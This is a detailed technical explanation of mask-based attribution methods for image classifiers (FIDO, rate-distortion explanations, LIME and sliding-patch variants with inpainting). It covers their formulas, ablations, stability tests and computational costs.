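A coin toss has no useful derivative. If θ_u rises from 0.70 to 0.71, the toss usually comes out the same, and occasionally it jumps from 0 to 1. Chang and colleagues therefore sample masks from the Concrete distribution, a continuous imitation of a coin toss. Korsch, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2023), in *Simplified Concrete Dropout*, a later paper that improves FIDO, write the sampling step as

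m_u = σ( [ log(θ_u ÷ (1 − θ_u)) + log(η ÷ (1 − η)) ] ÷ t )

where η is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, t is a constant called the temperature, and σ(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

With θ_u = 0.7 and t = 0.1, the mask value is 0.99 if η is 0.4 and 0.005 if η is 0.2. The value exceeds 0.5 exactly when η is greater than 1 − θ_u, which happens with probability θ_u, the same probability as the coin giving 1. But for any fixed η, the mask value now changes smoothly with θ_u, so gradient descent can be used to optimise θ_u.

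The temperature controls how close the values are to 0 or 1. When θ_u = 0.5, about 11% of the values fall between 0.1 and 0.9 at a temperature of 0.1, compared with the 80% that would at a temperature of 1.

A low temperature makes the gradient noisy, though. The derivative of m_u with respect to the log-odds of θ_u is m_u(1 − m_u) ÷ t. At t = 0.1 this is 2.5 for a value of 0.5 but only about 0.1 for a value of 0.99. Most of the gradient therefore comes from the few pixels with values near 0.5, and another set of random numbers would give a rather different gradient. Chang and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over a batch of several masks at each update, and they got unsatisfactory maps with fewer than four masks per batch. The gradient is also slightly biased, because it is computed from a continuous approximation of the coin toss.

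### The algorithm step by step

With the published settings, FIDO-CA works as follows on one image:

1. Set up a 56 × 56 grid of keep-probabilities, all equal to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of random masks from the grid with the Concrete formula at temperature 0.1, using bilinear interpolation (which blends neighbouring values) to go from the grid to 224 × 224 pixels.
3. For each mask, have DeepFill complete the photograph from the pixels that the mask keeps.
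4. Combine the kept pixels with the fill to get Φ(x, m).
5. Run the classifier on each combined image and compute the log-odds of class c.
6. Average the loss over the batch, with λ = 0.001, and add a total variation penalty with weight 0.01 on squared differences between neighbouring keep-probabilities.
7. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the keep-probabilities and update them with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. The learning rate starts at 0.05 and falls linearly.
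8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for 300 batches. The final keep-probabilities are the attribution map for the preservation objective. For the deletion objective, the map is 1 minus these values.

Optimising the mask takes about a minute per image on one graphics card. Chang and colleagues get a definite region from the map by keeping everything above 0.5. Agarwal and Nguyen, who ran the released code for their own comparison in 2020, report the same optimiser, learning rate, size penalty and grid.

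The descriptions of step 2 differ in one detail. Chang and colleagues write that they enlarge the keep-probabilities, which suggests that each pixel of the full image is then sampled separately. Korsch and colleagues describe FIDO as sampling a coarse mask and enlarging that, which would give soft-edged holes about 4 pixels wide. With either method, the first masks hide roughly half of the image in small scattered pieces. These holes look nothing like the rectangles DeepFill was trained on, but they are easy to fill. The early fills probably restore much of the original picture, so the classifier's score starts to depend heavily on the inpainter only when the holes have merged into larger areas.

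Because FIDO starts from random masks, it tries many combinations of distant regions in each batch. This is an advantage over Fong and Vedaldi's search, which only moves from one mask to a slightly different one. Chang and colleagues obtained similar maps with four different random seeds, though they show this for only a few pictures.

Masks optimised with an inpainter still needed the older safeguards. On finer grids and without the total variation penalty, maps made with DeepFill had small specks outside the object, although far fewer than maps made with a mean-colour fill. Chang and colleagues chose the 56 × 56 grid as a compromise between detail and specks, and found that too strong a smoothness penalty could erase real signal. The shape of a FIDO-CA map therefore depends on the grid and the penalty as well as on the classifier and the inpainter.

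### The size penalties as printed

The two losses above differ from the ones in Chang and colleagues' paper. Chang and colleagues define a mask value of 0 as a dropped pixel, as this text does, but they print the size penalty as λ‖m‖₁ for deletion and λ‖1 − m‖₁ for preservation. Taken literally, neither penalty would push the optimiser towards a small region. The deletion loss would penalise every pixel that the mask keeps, so the optimiser could replace the whole photograph, which would usually lower the score, without any penalty. The preservation loss would penalise replacing pixels, so the optimiser could hold the score up by keeping the whole photograph, again without any penalty.

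The published maps are compact, so the experiments can't have used those penalties with that meaning of 0 and 1. The formulas most likely come from a draft in which 1 meant replaced. The paper still follows that convention elsewhere. It writes the inpainter's input, which should be the visible pixels, as the pixels with mask value 0, and in describing the ablation it defines the hidden region as the pixels whose mask value exceeds a threshold. Korsch and colleagues print the same two penalties but define 1 as replaced, which makes both correct. Slides on the method, titled *counterfactual generation*, also describe the preservation search as hiding as much of the image as possible.

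### Does the gradient pass through the inpainter?

The shortcut of treating the fill as a constant leaves out the mask's effect on what the inpainter draws. For a greyscale image, the full derivative is

∂s/∂m_u = (∂s/∂Φ_u) × (x_u − x̂_u) + Σ_v (∂s/∂Φ_v) × (1 − m_v) × (∂x̂_v/∂m_u)

where v runs over all pixels. A colour image needs a further sum over the three channels. The sum over v covers the effect through the inpainter, and the shortcut drops it.

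Chang and colleagues do not say whether they included that sum. The steps in their pseudocode are to draw a fill, compute the loss and take its gradient with respect to θ, and these are compatible with both versions.

The shortened gradient still makes sense as an explanation method, because a preservation mask should leave out content that the surroundings already imply. If DeepFill reproduces a patch of sky almost exactly, x_u − x̂_u is close to zero there and keeping the patch barely affects the score. The size penalty then removes the patch from the mask.

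The shortened gradient leaves out the sum, so it does not include the effect of keeping one pixel on what the inpainter draws in others, although the optimiser still receives a new fill for each new mask. For example, keeping a bird's eye might lead the inpainter to draw a head around it, which could raise the score much more than the eye alone. The two versions could therefore select different regions, and anyone who reimplements FIDO has to choose which gradient to use.

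### The ablation

FIDO replaced the continuous mask with sampled binary masks and the heuristic fill with an inpainter. To separate the effects of these changes, Chang and colleagues also combined DeepFill with Fong and Vedaldi's continuous mask. They thresholded the mask to decide which pixels DeepFill should treat as hidden, and tried eight thresholds from 0 to 1. The test used 1,000 ImageNet validation images and a ResNet classifier.

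| Mask | Fill | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Blur | 1.097 | 61.3% |
| Continuous | Random | 0.912 | 55.0% |
| Continuous, threshold 0.1 | DeepFill | 1.426 | 90.2% |
| Continuous, threshold 0.3 | DeepFill | 0.535 | 79.1% |
| Continuous, threshold 0.4 | DeepFill | 0.595 | 57.5% |
| Continuous, threshold 0.5 | DeepFill | 1.103 | 63.1% |
| Sampled binary (FIDO) | Blur | 0.763 | 48.7% |
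| Sampled binary (FIDO) | Random | 0.784 | 53.3% |
| Sampled binary (FIDO-CA) | DeepFill | −0.092 | 52.1% |

FIDO-CA scores −0.092 on the saliency metric, where lower is better, compared with 0.535 for the best thresholded mask. Because the metric is a logarithm, this means the typical ratio of rectangle area to class probability is about 1.9 times as large for the thresholded mask. Starting from the continuous mask with blur, sampled binary masks alone improve the score by 0.33 and DeepFill alone by at most 0.56. Together they improve it by 1.19, more than the sum of the two. This fits the argument about half-transparent masks, that an inpainter helps most when the mask clearly marks what is hidden.

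The thresholded version is also very sensitive to the choice of threshold. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 barely changes the saliency metric but lowers the localisation error by more than 20 percentage points, and raising it to 0.5 makes the saliency metric much worse. One reason may be that a pixel on the visible side of the threshold is filled with its own value, so its mask value has no effect on the classifier. Only the penalties then move the mask value, until it crosses the threshold and that part of the picture suddenly disappears.

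However, the comparison may put the continuous masks at a disadvantage. Chang and colleagues observed that Fong and Vedaldi's method needs a size penalty about five times as high as FIDO's to produce similar-looking maps. But they used λ = 0.001 for both in their main pixel-removal test, and they don't give a separate value for the ablation. If the ablation also used equal penalties, the continuous masks were probably larger than necessary, and larger masks do worse on the saliency metric. Picking the best of eight thresholds on the same images biases the comparison the other way, by making the thresholded version look better than it should.

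Comparing the three FIDO rows avoids this problem, since only the fill differs. DeepFill improves the saliency metric by more than 0.8 over both heuristic fills, but it doesn't improve localisation, where blur has the lowest error of the three.

### Less noisy masks, and a return to blur

Korsch and colleagues looked for the source of FIDO's noisy gradients and found one in the arithmetic. Programs usually store each keep-probability as θ = σ(ϑ), where ϑ can be any number, so that it can't leave the range from 0 to 1. The Concrete formula then takes a logarithm that undoes the sigmoid. Cancelling these steps by hand leaves

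m_u = σ( (ϑ_u + η̂) ÷ t ), with η̂ = log(η ÷ (1 − η))

The two formulas are mathematically equivalent, but the shorter one leaves less room for rounding errors. In a test with 30 runs of 100 steps each, Korsch and colleagues found that the size of the gradient varied less between runs with the shorter formula, apart from one outlier. The change can't remove the noise from sampling different masks, since it doesn't change the distribution of the masks.

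They tried the method on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species. With 30 optimisation steps and only four masks per batch, the original version marked bits of background and a tree branch, while the new version gave nearly the same mask with four masks as with sixteen. In four example blackbird pictures, the intersection over union of the mask and the bird's outline rose from 0.06–0.25 to 0.26–0.46. These are illustrations, not an average over the dataset, but they show that FIDO's results can depend on numerical details unrelated to the classifier or the fill.

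Korsch and colleagues went back to blur for the fill, on the practical grounds that GAN fills need a lot of computation and an inpainter trained on images related to those under study. They also group blur with GANs as fills that take the image content into account, and cite Chang and colleagues for the claim that such fills work better than random or fixed values. The ablation doesn't support that claim for blur. On the saliency metric, FIDO scored 0.763 with blur, 0.784 with random values and −0.092 with DeepFill.

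Blur is better justified when the task is to tell blackbird species apart. Two blackbird species differ in small details such as a patch of colour, and blur removes fine detail while leaving a recognisable bird. The experimenter wants to know which details the classifier needs to tell one bird from another, so may not want the inpainter to remove the bird.

Korsch and colleagues also combined the results of the two objectives into one map:

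θ_joint = √( θ_preservation ⊙ (1 − θ_deletion) )

A pixel scores highly only if the preservation search keeps it and the deletion search replaces it. The formula uses 1 for kept pixels, but the paper's losses use 1 for replaced pixels, so copying both without adjusting one inverts the map. A journal version by Korsch and colleagues appeared in 2025.

### When the inpainter restores the evidence

*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) criticises generative fills in general. An inpainter can predict features that the visible pixels already imply, and the search then gives those features no importance. This removes many artefacts, but it can also remove pixels that affect the classifier. If the inpainter draws a convincing second wing whenever the first is visible, a preservation mask needs to keep only one wing, even if the classifier uses both.

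The paper's alternative is a fill that is as unrelated to the original content as possible while keeping the whole image realistic. The idea comes from knockoffs in statistics, which are artificial variables that help researchers decide which real variables matter. Korsch and colleagues report that this fill worked better than others on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pictures of handwritten digits, but that in 2023 there was no way to produce it for colour photographs.

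The disagreement comes partly from what the map is meant to measure and partly from the inpainter. Under the conditional average, the map should leave out a wing that the rest of the picture fully implies. But if the inpainter is more certain of the second wing than the photographs justify, the wing's low score is a false negative. A FIDO map alone can't show which of these has happened.

### Rate-distortion explanations

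Another group arrived at nearly the same search from information theory. Rate-distortion theory studies lossy compression: how much of a signal one can discard before the reconstruction becomes too poor. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, applied this idea to explanations with an inpainting network. The rate is the number of input components that the mask keeps, and the distortion is the expected change in the model's output when the inpainter replaces the others:

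minimise over m: ½ E[ (f(x) − f(Φ(x, m)))² ] + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the model's score for the class it originally predicted. The fill is x̂ = G(x, m, n), where n is random noise. The same mask can therefore produce different completions, and E averages over them.

The rate-distortion objective is close to the preservation objective. Both keep a small part of the input, replace the rest and penalise the amount kept. But preservation maximises the score, whereas rate-distortion penalises any change in it. Suppose the original score is 10, and two masks of the same size give scores of 13 and 10. Preservation selects the first mask. Rate-distortion selects the second, because it has no distortion, while the first has a distortion of ½ × 3² = 4.5. The second mask seems better for explaining the classifier's score for the original photograph, since a mask that raises the score has left out evidence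 against the class.

The squared difference also reacts to variation between fills. It splits into two parts:

E[ (f(x) − f(Φ))² ] = ( f(x) − E[f(Φ)] )² + Var[f(Φ)]

The term E[f(Φ)] is the average over completions that the conditional formula requires. The variance measures how much the output changes from one completion to another. In the drake example with the head hidden, the original probability is 0.95 and the average is 0.64, so the squared gap is 0.096. The variance is 0.104, so more than half of the distortion arises because the classifier's output depends on which head the inpainter draws. A mask could have an average equal to the original probability and still have high distortion if the outputs vary widely between completions.

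DeepFill returns a single completion, so this variance is always zero for a fixed mask. The rate-distortion loss can use more of a random inpainter's output, but it requires such an inpainter and several fills per mask to estimate the average.

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) generalised the approach in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*. They aim to minimise the distortion while keeping at most ℓ components. Nobody can solve this exactly for large inputs, so they offer three approximations. The first optimises a continuous mask. The second samples binary masks with the Concrete distribution, as FIDO does. The third starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the distortion most, which is practical only when there are few components to try or few to keep.

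Their table of fills lists constants, noise and blur as out-of-distribution and an inpainting GAN as in-distribution. The GAN's label also depends on the approximation, because a continuous mask value of 0.4 produces the same double exposure however good the GAN is. Heiß and colleagues expected the size penalty to push the values to 0 or 1, and report seeing no values in between in practice.

The distortion also depends on whether it compares the classifier's raw class scores or the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them. Adding 3 to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged but creates a squared difference of 9 if the distortion uses raw scores. Kolek and colleagues point out that only a distortion based on probabilities is unaffected by such shifts. However, they used raw scores in their experiment with an inpainting GAN, which repeats the one by Heiß and colleagues.

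### What the rate-distortion experiments tested

That experiment used sound, with a model that identified instruments from single notes. Each mask specified which frequencies to keep, separately for magnitude (how strong a frequency is) and phase (where its wave is in the cycle). Heiß and colleagues trained their own small inpainter, with about 737,000 parameters, against a critic. The inpainter did not fully converge, but they judged its completions satisfactory. They sampled masks with the Concrete distribution at temperature 0.1 and optimised for a million steps per explanation.

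For a guitar note, the map marked frequencies between 30 and 60 Hz, where only guitars in the dataset have a characteristic slope. For a bass note, it marked the range from 100 to 230 Hz. It also marked frequencies at which the note had almost no sound, which suggests that the classifier uses the absence of sound as evidence. Filling with zeros could hardly have revealed this, because replacing near-silence with silence changes almost nothing. An inpainter can put a plausible sound there, and the resulting change in the classifier's output shows that the silence mattered. The same should hold for photographs in which an empty area counts as evidence.

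Heiß and colleagues also optimised one pair of keep-probabilities for each instrument, to see whether the classifier relied more on magnitude or phase as a whole. For guitars the probability was 0.0 for magnitude and 0.999 for phase, while for strings it was 1.0 and 0.0. For mallet instruments both were low, at 0.005 and 0.217. Heiß and colleagues explain that the distortion was small compared with the size penalty even when the inpainter replaced the entire signal, so keeping any of it brought little benefit. A low value can therefore mean that the penalty was too high, and they conclude that λ generally needs adjusting for each case.

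Their other experiment used maps of radio signal strength in cities, with a second prediction model as the inpainter and the step-by-step search. Kolek and colleagues used Gaussian noise as the fill when explaining photographs, and their wavelet-based method, CartoonX, did the same. The two papers therefore show that the search can run with a learned inpainter, but they don't test whether an inpainter improves rate-distortion explanations of photographs.

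Computing time is one obstacle. Kolek and colleagues took 2,000 steps per photograph and averaged over 64 samples of noise at each step, which makes 128,000 fills. DeepFill takes 0.2 seconds to fill a 512 × 512 image, so it would need about seven hours to produce that many. Smaller images, batching and fewer samples would reduce the time considerably, but noise takes almost no time to generate by comparison.

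### Diffusion models as the inpainter

A diffusion model would give a mask optimiser varied completions and would accept more hole shapes than DeepFill. No well-known method from 2025 or 2026 seems to optimise a mask with diffusion fills, and the number of fills required is a likely reason. FIDO uses 300 batches of at least four masks, so it needs at least 1,200 fills per image. With RePaint's published schedule, that means running the diffusion network about 2.9 million times.

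Faster samplers reduce this computation. The examples from *InverFill* use four steps per fill, and at that rate 1,200 fills take 4,800 network runs. If the optimiser treats each fill as a constant, this would be feasible on a single graphics card, although it would still take much more computation than blur.

FIDO's scattered early masks might be a bigger problem than the amount of computation. Stable Diffusion works on a grid in which each cell represents 8 × 8 pixels, and *InverFill* shrinks the mask to such a grid before blending the known and generated parts. On a 512 × 512 image, one cell of FIDO's 56 × 56 grid covers about 9 × 9 pixels, so many of the holes would be hardly larger than one cell of Stable Diffusion's grid. A 32 × 32 grid of keep-probabilities would match the 16 × 16 patches that Cohen and colleagues used, but the resulting map would be coarser.

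## Inpainting in sliding-patch, superpixel and greedy-mask methods

FIDO combined a new fill with a new way of searching for masks. The sliding-patch method and LIME are simpler to adapt because both choose which pixels to hide without regard to the fill, so an inpainter can replace the grey fill with no other changes. In 2020 Agarwal and Nguyen put DeepFill into both methods and into a revised version of Fong and Vedaldi's blur masks. They called the new versions SP-G, LIME-G and MP2-G, where G stands for the inpainter. They tested all three on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, using a separate ResNet-50 classifier and a separate DeepFill for each dataset.

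### How the three methods work

SP-G follows the grey-patch procedure, with the same 29 × 29 pixel square and stride of 3 pixels, but at each position it fills the square with DeepFill's completion instead of grey. The experimenter no longer has to choose a colour, but the patch size and stride are still arbitrary. Each score uses one completion, so it is a one-sample version of the conditional average.

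LIME-G keeps LIME's default 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. For each sample, DeepFill fills all the hidden superpixels in a single run. LIME normally hides each superpixel with probability one half, so a typical sample is missing about half of the photograph in scattered pieces, twice the area of the largest hole DeepFill was trained to fill.

The new fill may also change the weight each sample gets in LIME's fit. Agarwal and Nguyen describe the weights as depending on the distance between the altered image and the original, a distance that changes with the fill. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026), which later put a newer inpainter into LIME, describes the weights as higher when a sample hides fewer superpixels. Weights of that kind don't depend on the fill.

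The blur-mask method needed more than a new fill. In preliminary experiments, for which they published no data, Agarwal and Nguyen found that adding an inpainter to Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation didn't make the maps more accurate. They blamed the instability of the optimisation and the strong influence of its penalties. They therefore replaced it with a greedy search, MP2, which uses a binary mask of 28 × 28 cells:

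1. Start with every cell set to 1, so that the mask keeps the whole photograph.
2. Compute the gradient of the class probability with respect to each cell.
3. Change the two cells with the largest gradients from 1 to 0.
4. Fill the hidden cells and run the classifier again.
5. Stop if the class probability has fallen to chance, which is 0.001 for ImageNet and 0.003 for Places365. Otherwise go back to step 2.

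MP2 fills the hidden cells with blur and MP2-G fills them with DeepFill. The greedy search drops four hyperparameters of the original method: the size penalty, the total variation penalty, the random shifts and the fixed number of 300 steps. It adds two settings, the number of cells per step and the probability at which to stop. It never restores a cell, so an early mistake stays in the mask. Agarwal and Nguyen took the selection rule from JSMA, an attack that fools a classifier by altering its most influential pixels, so the search has little protection against adversarial masks beyond its coarse cells and its fill.

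The comparison between MP2-G and MP2 shows what DeepFill contributes, because Fong and Vedaldi's method differs from MP2-G in its search as well as its fill. Most of the improvement in localisation error, for example, came from the greedy search, which reduced it from 29.35% to 24.4%. DeepFill reduced it only slightly further, to 24.03%.

The published formulas for MP2-G leave open whether the gradient treats the fill as a constant. If it does, the gradient at each cell is proportional to x − x̂. With an inpainter that returned the visible pixels unchanged, this difference would be zero at every cell the search could still pick, so the gradient could not rank them. DeepFill's raw output only approximates the visible pixels, so the gradient might not be zero, but the search would then favour cells that DeepFill reproduces badly. A new implementation needs another way to rank the visible cells,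 such as a gradient passed through the inpainter.

Masking until the class probability falls to chance, 0.001, also causes problems. Blur often leaves a photograph recognisable, so MP2 can hide every cell without reaching chance and produce a map that covers the whole image. An inpainter makes chance easier to reach, but the target is still strict. If reeds and water alone give "heron" a probability of 0.05, MP2-G has to mask reeds as well after it has removed the bird.

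### What the fills cost

At 0.2 seconds per fill, DeepFill takes about 15 minutes for SP-G and 200 seconds for the 1,000 samples of LIME-G. MP2-G hides two of its 784 cells at each step, so it needs at most 392 fills, or 78 seconds. A mask that covers a quarter of the image takes 98 fills, or about 20 seconds. These times exclude the classifier's running time. They are probably too high for the 2020 experiments, which ran DeepFill at 256 × 256 pixels, because the 0.2 seconds is for 512 × 512 images. Without a graphics card, a fill took 1.5 seconds, which would bring SP-G to 1.8 hours.

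GAN inpainting has since become fast. Lindl and colleagues measured 4.4 seconds for an ordinary LIME explanation and 8.7 seconds for a LIME-G explanation on an NVIDIA L40 graphics card. If both used the usual 1,000 samples, DeepFill added about 4 milliseconds per sample.

Diffusion models vary far more in speed. For images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, *InverFill* reports 3.35 seconds for SDXL-Inpainting, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion, with 30 steps, and 0.37 seconds for SANA-Sprint with two. RePaint is much slower. *A Well-Posed Fourth-Order Navier-Stokes Model for Image Inpainting* (2026) reports about 540 seconds for a single image of 256 × 256 pixels. The table shows these times multiplied by the number of fills.

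| Inpainter | One fill | SP-G (4,356 fills) | LIME-G (1,000 fills) | MP2-G (at most 392 fills) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFill, as timed in 2020 | 0.2 s | 15 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| SANA-Sprint, 2 steps | 0.37 s | 27 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| SDXL-Inpainting, 30 steps | 3.35 s | 4.1 hours | 56 minutes | 22 minutes |
| RePaint | 540 s | 27 days | 6.3 days | 2.5 days |

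The image sizes and graphics cards differ, so only the large differences mean much. *A Non-Reference Diffusion-Based Restoration Framework for Landsat 7 ETM+ SLC-off Imagery* (2026) also reports a large difference on a single laptop graphics card, where RePaint took 423 seconds and a four-step diffusion model built to repair satellite images took 0.4 seconds.

The holes in SP-G and LIME-G don't depend on the classifier, so an experimenter can save time by computing the fills for a photograph once and reusing them for every class and classifier. MP2-G's fills can't be reused this way, because each new hole depends on the classifier's gradient. A coarser grid also saves time. With a stride of 15 pixels, SP-G needs only 14 × 14 = 196 fills, which SDXL-Inpainting could produce in 11 minutes. But all of these figures assume one completion per hole, and averaging over ten would multiply them by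 ten and cancel most of the savings.

### Why grey makes the maps unsteady

Agarwal and Nguyen illustrate the effect with an ImageNet photograph of a nail and a larger patch of 53 × 53 pixels. As the grey patch slides along a row towards the nail, the probability of "nail" starts to fall while the patch is still well to the side. It declines gradually and approaches zero once the patch covers most of the nail, so the map shows a large blob around the nail. With DeepFill, the probability stays fairly level along the row and drops substantially only when the patch covers a major part of the nail, to 0.394 in one such position. The high scores in this map stay close to the nail.

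The same difference appeared across 1,000 random ImageNet images. When the 53 × 53 patch lay outside the labelled object box, the probability changed by 0.09 on average with grey and by 0.04 with inpainting. Some of that change may reflect the classifier's use of an object's surroundings. The extra 0.05 comes from the fill, because the photographs and patch size were the same for both. A grey square adds a foreign object wherever it is placed, and this object grows with the patch, which would explain why the grey maps depend so much on patch size.

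Grey fill also disturbs LIME by skewing the classifier's labels towards a few classes. Agarwal and Nguyen looked at the top label for 100,000 of LIME's grey samples, 500 from each of 200 photographs. About 20.5% were labelled "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), compared with the 0.3% expected if labels were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. The labels of the inpainted samples were spread almost evenly. The photographs weren't chosen at random, though. Inpainting had made LIME's maps steadier for half of them and less steady for the rest, so the exact share may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

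When the classifier labels a sample as a jigsaw puzzle, it gives the original class a probability close to zero, whichever superpixels are hidden. If this happens for nearly all samples, the linear model has only tiny differences to fit, and a new batch of random samples produces a different map.

An inpainter can cause the opposite problem. Agarwal and Nguyen examined a set of photographs on which LIME-G was less steady than LIME, and found that the classifier still gave the inpainted samples a high probability for the original class. The linear model then has just as little variation in probability to fit. LIME seems to need fills that sometimes remove the evidence and sometimes leave it, and a realistic fill doesn't guarantee this. The photographs on which grey did better were mostly of birds and medium-sized objects (see the earlier comparison of inpainters).

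### The robustness tests of 2020

Agarwal and Nguyen measured steadiness by explaining 1,000 images from each dataset repeatedly, changing one setting at a time. For the sliding patch, they used five sizes, from 5 × 5 to 53 × 53 pixels. For LIME, they used five random seeds, with 500 samples per map instead of the usual 1,000, and either 50 or 150 superpixels. For the greedy search, they used masks of 28 × 28, 56 × 56 and 112 × 112 cells. They compared every pair of maps of the same image.

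The three similarity measures all equal 1 for identical maps. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness, the HOG correlation compares the directions of edges, and the Spearman correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. The averages for ImageNet were:

| Setting that changes | Method | SSIM | HOG correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size | Grey patch | 0.698 | 0.604 | 0.404 |
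| Patch size | SP-G | 0.781 | 0.691 | 0.317 |
| Seed, 50 superpixels | LIME | 0.553 | 0.848 | 0.573 |
| Seed, 50 superpixels | LIME-G | 0.647 | 0.896 | 0.667 |
| Seed, 150 superpixels | LIME | 0.163 | 0.708 | 0.155 |
| Seed, 150 superpixels | LIME-G | 0.371 | 0.776 | 0.379 |
| Mask size | MP2 | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.522 |
| Mask size | MP2-G | 0.479 | 0.569 | 0.698 |

Inpainting did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. In the other two, the SSIM scores of MP2 and MP2-G are practically equal, and SP-G had a worse Spearman correlation than the grey patch. Agarwal and Nguyen call this last result "on par", citing the high standard deviations of 0.261 and 0.206. But these measure the spread between individual images. With 1,000 images, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.01, so a gap of 0.087 is unlikely to be chance. The gap was even larger on Places365 (0.452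 for grey and 0.332 for SP-G).

Small patches may be responsible, because DeepFill can restore a 5 × 5 pixel hole almost perfectly. Nearly every position therefore gets a score close to zero, and tiny differences decide the ranking. SSIM and the HOG correlation probably depend less on the order of pixels in the flat parts of a map.

LIME gives the strongest evidence, because two runs that differ only in their random seed should produce the same map, so any disagreement between them is sampling error. Inpainting's advantage also grew as the task became harder. The gap in SSIM rose from 0.094 with 50 superpixels, where there are 10 samples per coefficient, to 0.208 with 150 superpixels, where there are only 3.3. This is a 2.2-fold increase, although the paper's text gives it as roughly threefold.

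The patch-size test is harder to interpret because hiding an eye and hiding a whole head are different interventions, so maps made with small and large patches should differ to some extent. A method can also be steady without being accurate, since one that gave every photograph the same map would score 1 on all three measures.

### A newer inpainter and a different result

In 2026, Lindl and colleagues used LaMa, a GAN-trained inpainter with 27 million parameters, to fill masked regions in LIME. LaMa uses Fourier transforms to combine information from the whole image, which helps it fill large holes. They compared their method, LILI, with LIME-G and ordinary LIME, using Inception-v3 as the classifier.

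When LIME masks an object's superpixels, a thin rim of the object often stays visible, and LaMa can restore the object from it. In a photograph of three rose hips, LaMa redrew the fruit this way, so the sample still looked much like the original. Lindl and colleagues therefore expanded the hole around each superpixel by a few pixels. With an expansion of 8 pixels, LaMa filled the hole with background. However, the expanded holes overlap, so a superpixel that the linear model counts as visible may have lost its edges.

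They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure how natural the samples were as inputs to the network. FID compares two sets of images by their Inception-v3 features, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. With 10,000 photographs and five samples of each, LaMa scored 6.7, LIME's standard fill 30.5 and DeepFill 56.5. By this measure, LIME-G's samples were less natural than ordinary LIME's, which casts doubt on the explanation that LIME-G was steadier in 2020 because its samples were closer to real photographs. FID also has a weakness here, because a fill that restored every photograph exactly would score close to zero while hiding nothing.

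The stability test also contradicted the 2020 result. Lindl and colleagues made ten maps for each of 100 images, using the same superpixels but new random samples, and measured how consistently the maps ranked the ten strongest superpixels. LIME had a Kendall's W of 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723 (0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement).

The two tests differ in several ways, including the classifier, the number of samples per map and the measure of agreement, but the most important difference may be LIME's fill. Agarwal and Nguyen used grey, whereas Lindl and colleagues used the LIME software's default, which paints each superpixel in its average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared average colours with single colours such as black, white and red, and found that average colours hid less from the classifier. The difference grew as the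 superpixels became smaller. Average colours therefore probably leave many of LIME's samples recognisable, which gives the linear model more variation to fit than grey does. If so, Agarwal and Nguyen's result holds for LIME with a grey fill but not with the default fill, which most people use.

Lindl and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that an inpainter's fill for one superpixel depends on which others are hidden. A small invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a dog takes up two superpixels, and the inpainter can restore the whole dog from either one:

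| Visible parts of the dog | Probability with average colour | Probability with inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If all four combinations occur equally often and carry equal weight, the linear model gives each superpixel a coefficient of 0.4 with either fill. It fits every sample exactly with average colour but is off by 0.2 on every sample with inpainting. With inpainting, random batches that contain the combinations in different proportions will therefore produce different coefficients. Better inpainting can thus make LIME's coefficients less stable, even when every sample looks natural.

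### Shapley values and diffusion fills

In the dog example, SP-G would give both halves of the dog a score of zero if its patch covered only one of them at a time. Shapley values avoid this by adding a superpixel to many different sets of visible ones and averaging its effect. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, write the value of superpixel i as

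φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of superpixels, and the sum runs over every set S of visible superpixels that doesn't include i, where s is the size of S. The function v gives the classifier's score for a set when the fill covers everything outside it. Blücher and colleagues use the logarithm of the class probability, but this example uses the plain probability for simplicity. With inpainting, one half of the dog adds 0.8 when the other half is hidden and 0 when it is visible, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

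With 25 superpixels there are more than 33 million sets, so Blücher and colleagues estimate the values from a random selection. One of their five fills is a RePaint-type diffusion model. Its output looks natural but can still mislead the classifier. A constant colour such as grey may trigger a class such as "checkerboard", while a diffusion model may generate a recognisable object of some other class and push the prediction towards that class. This risk should be greatest for sets with few visible superpixels, since the model then generates most of the picture. Blücher and colleagues note that averaging over several completions might help, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of completions.

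To compare the fills, Blücher and colleagues hid random superpixels and measured how much of the original class probability remained. The choice of fill affected this probability more than anything else they varied. The variation, measured as the interquartile range, was 0.188 for the fill, 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels.

The effect of a fill also depends on how the classifier was trained. A standard ResNet-50 did poorly when the fill was the dataset's average colour, but one trained with a newer procedure still predicted the correct class confidently when much of the image was missing. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to heavy augmentation (deliberately altering the training images), which taught the network to ignore flat patches. Agarwal and Nguyen used standard classifiers, so a grey fill may do less damage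 to the maps of a network trained with a newer procedure.

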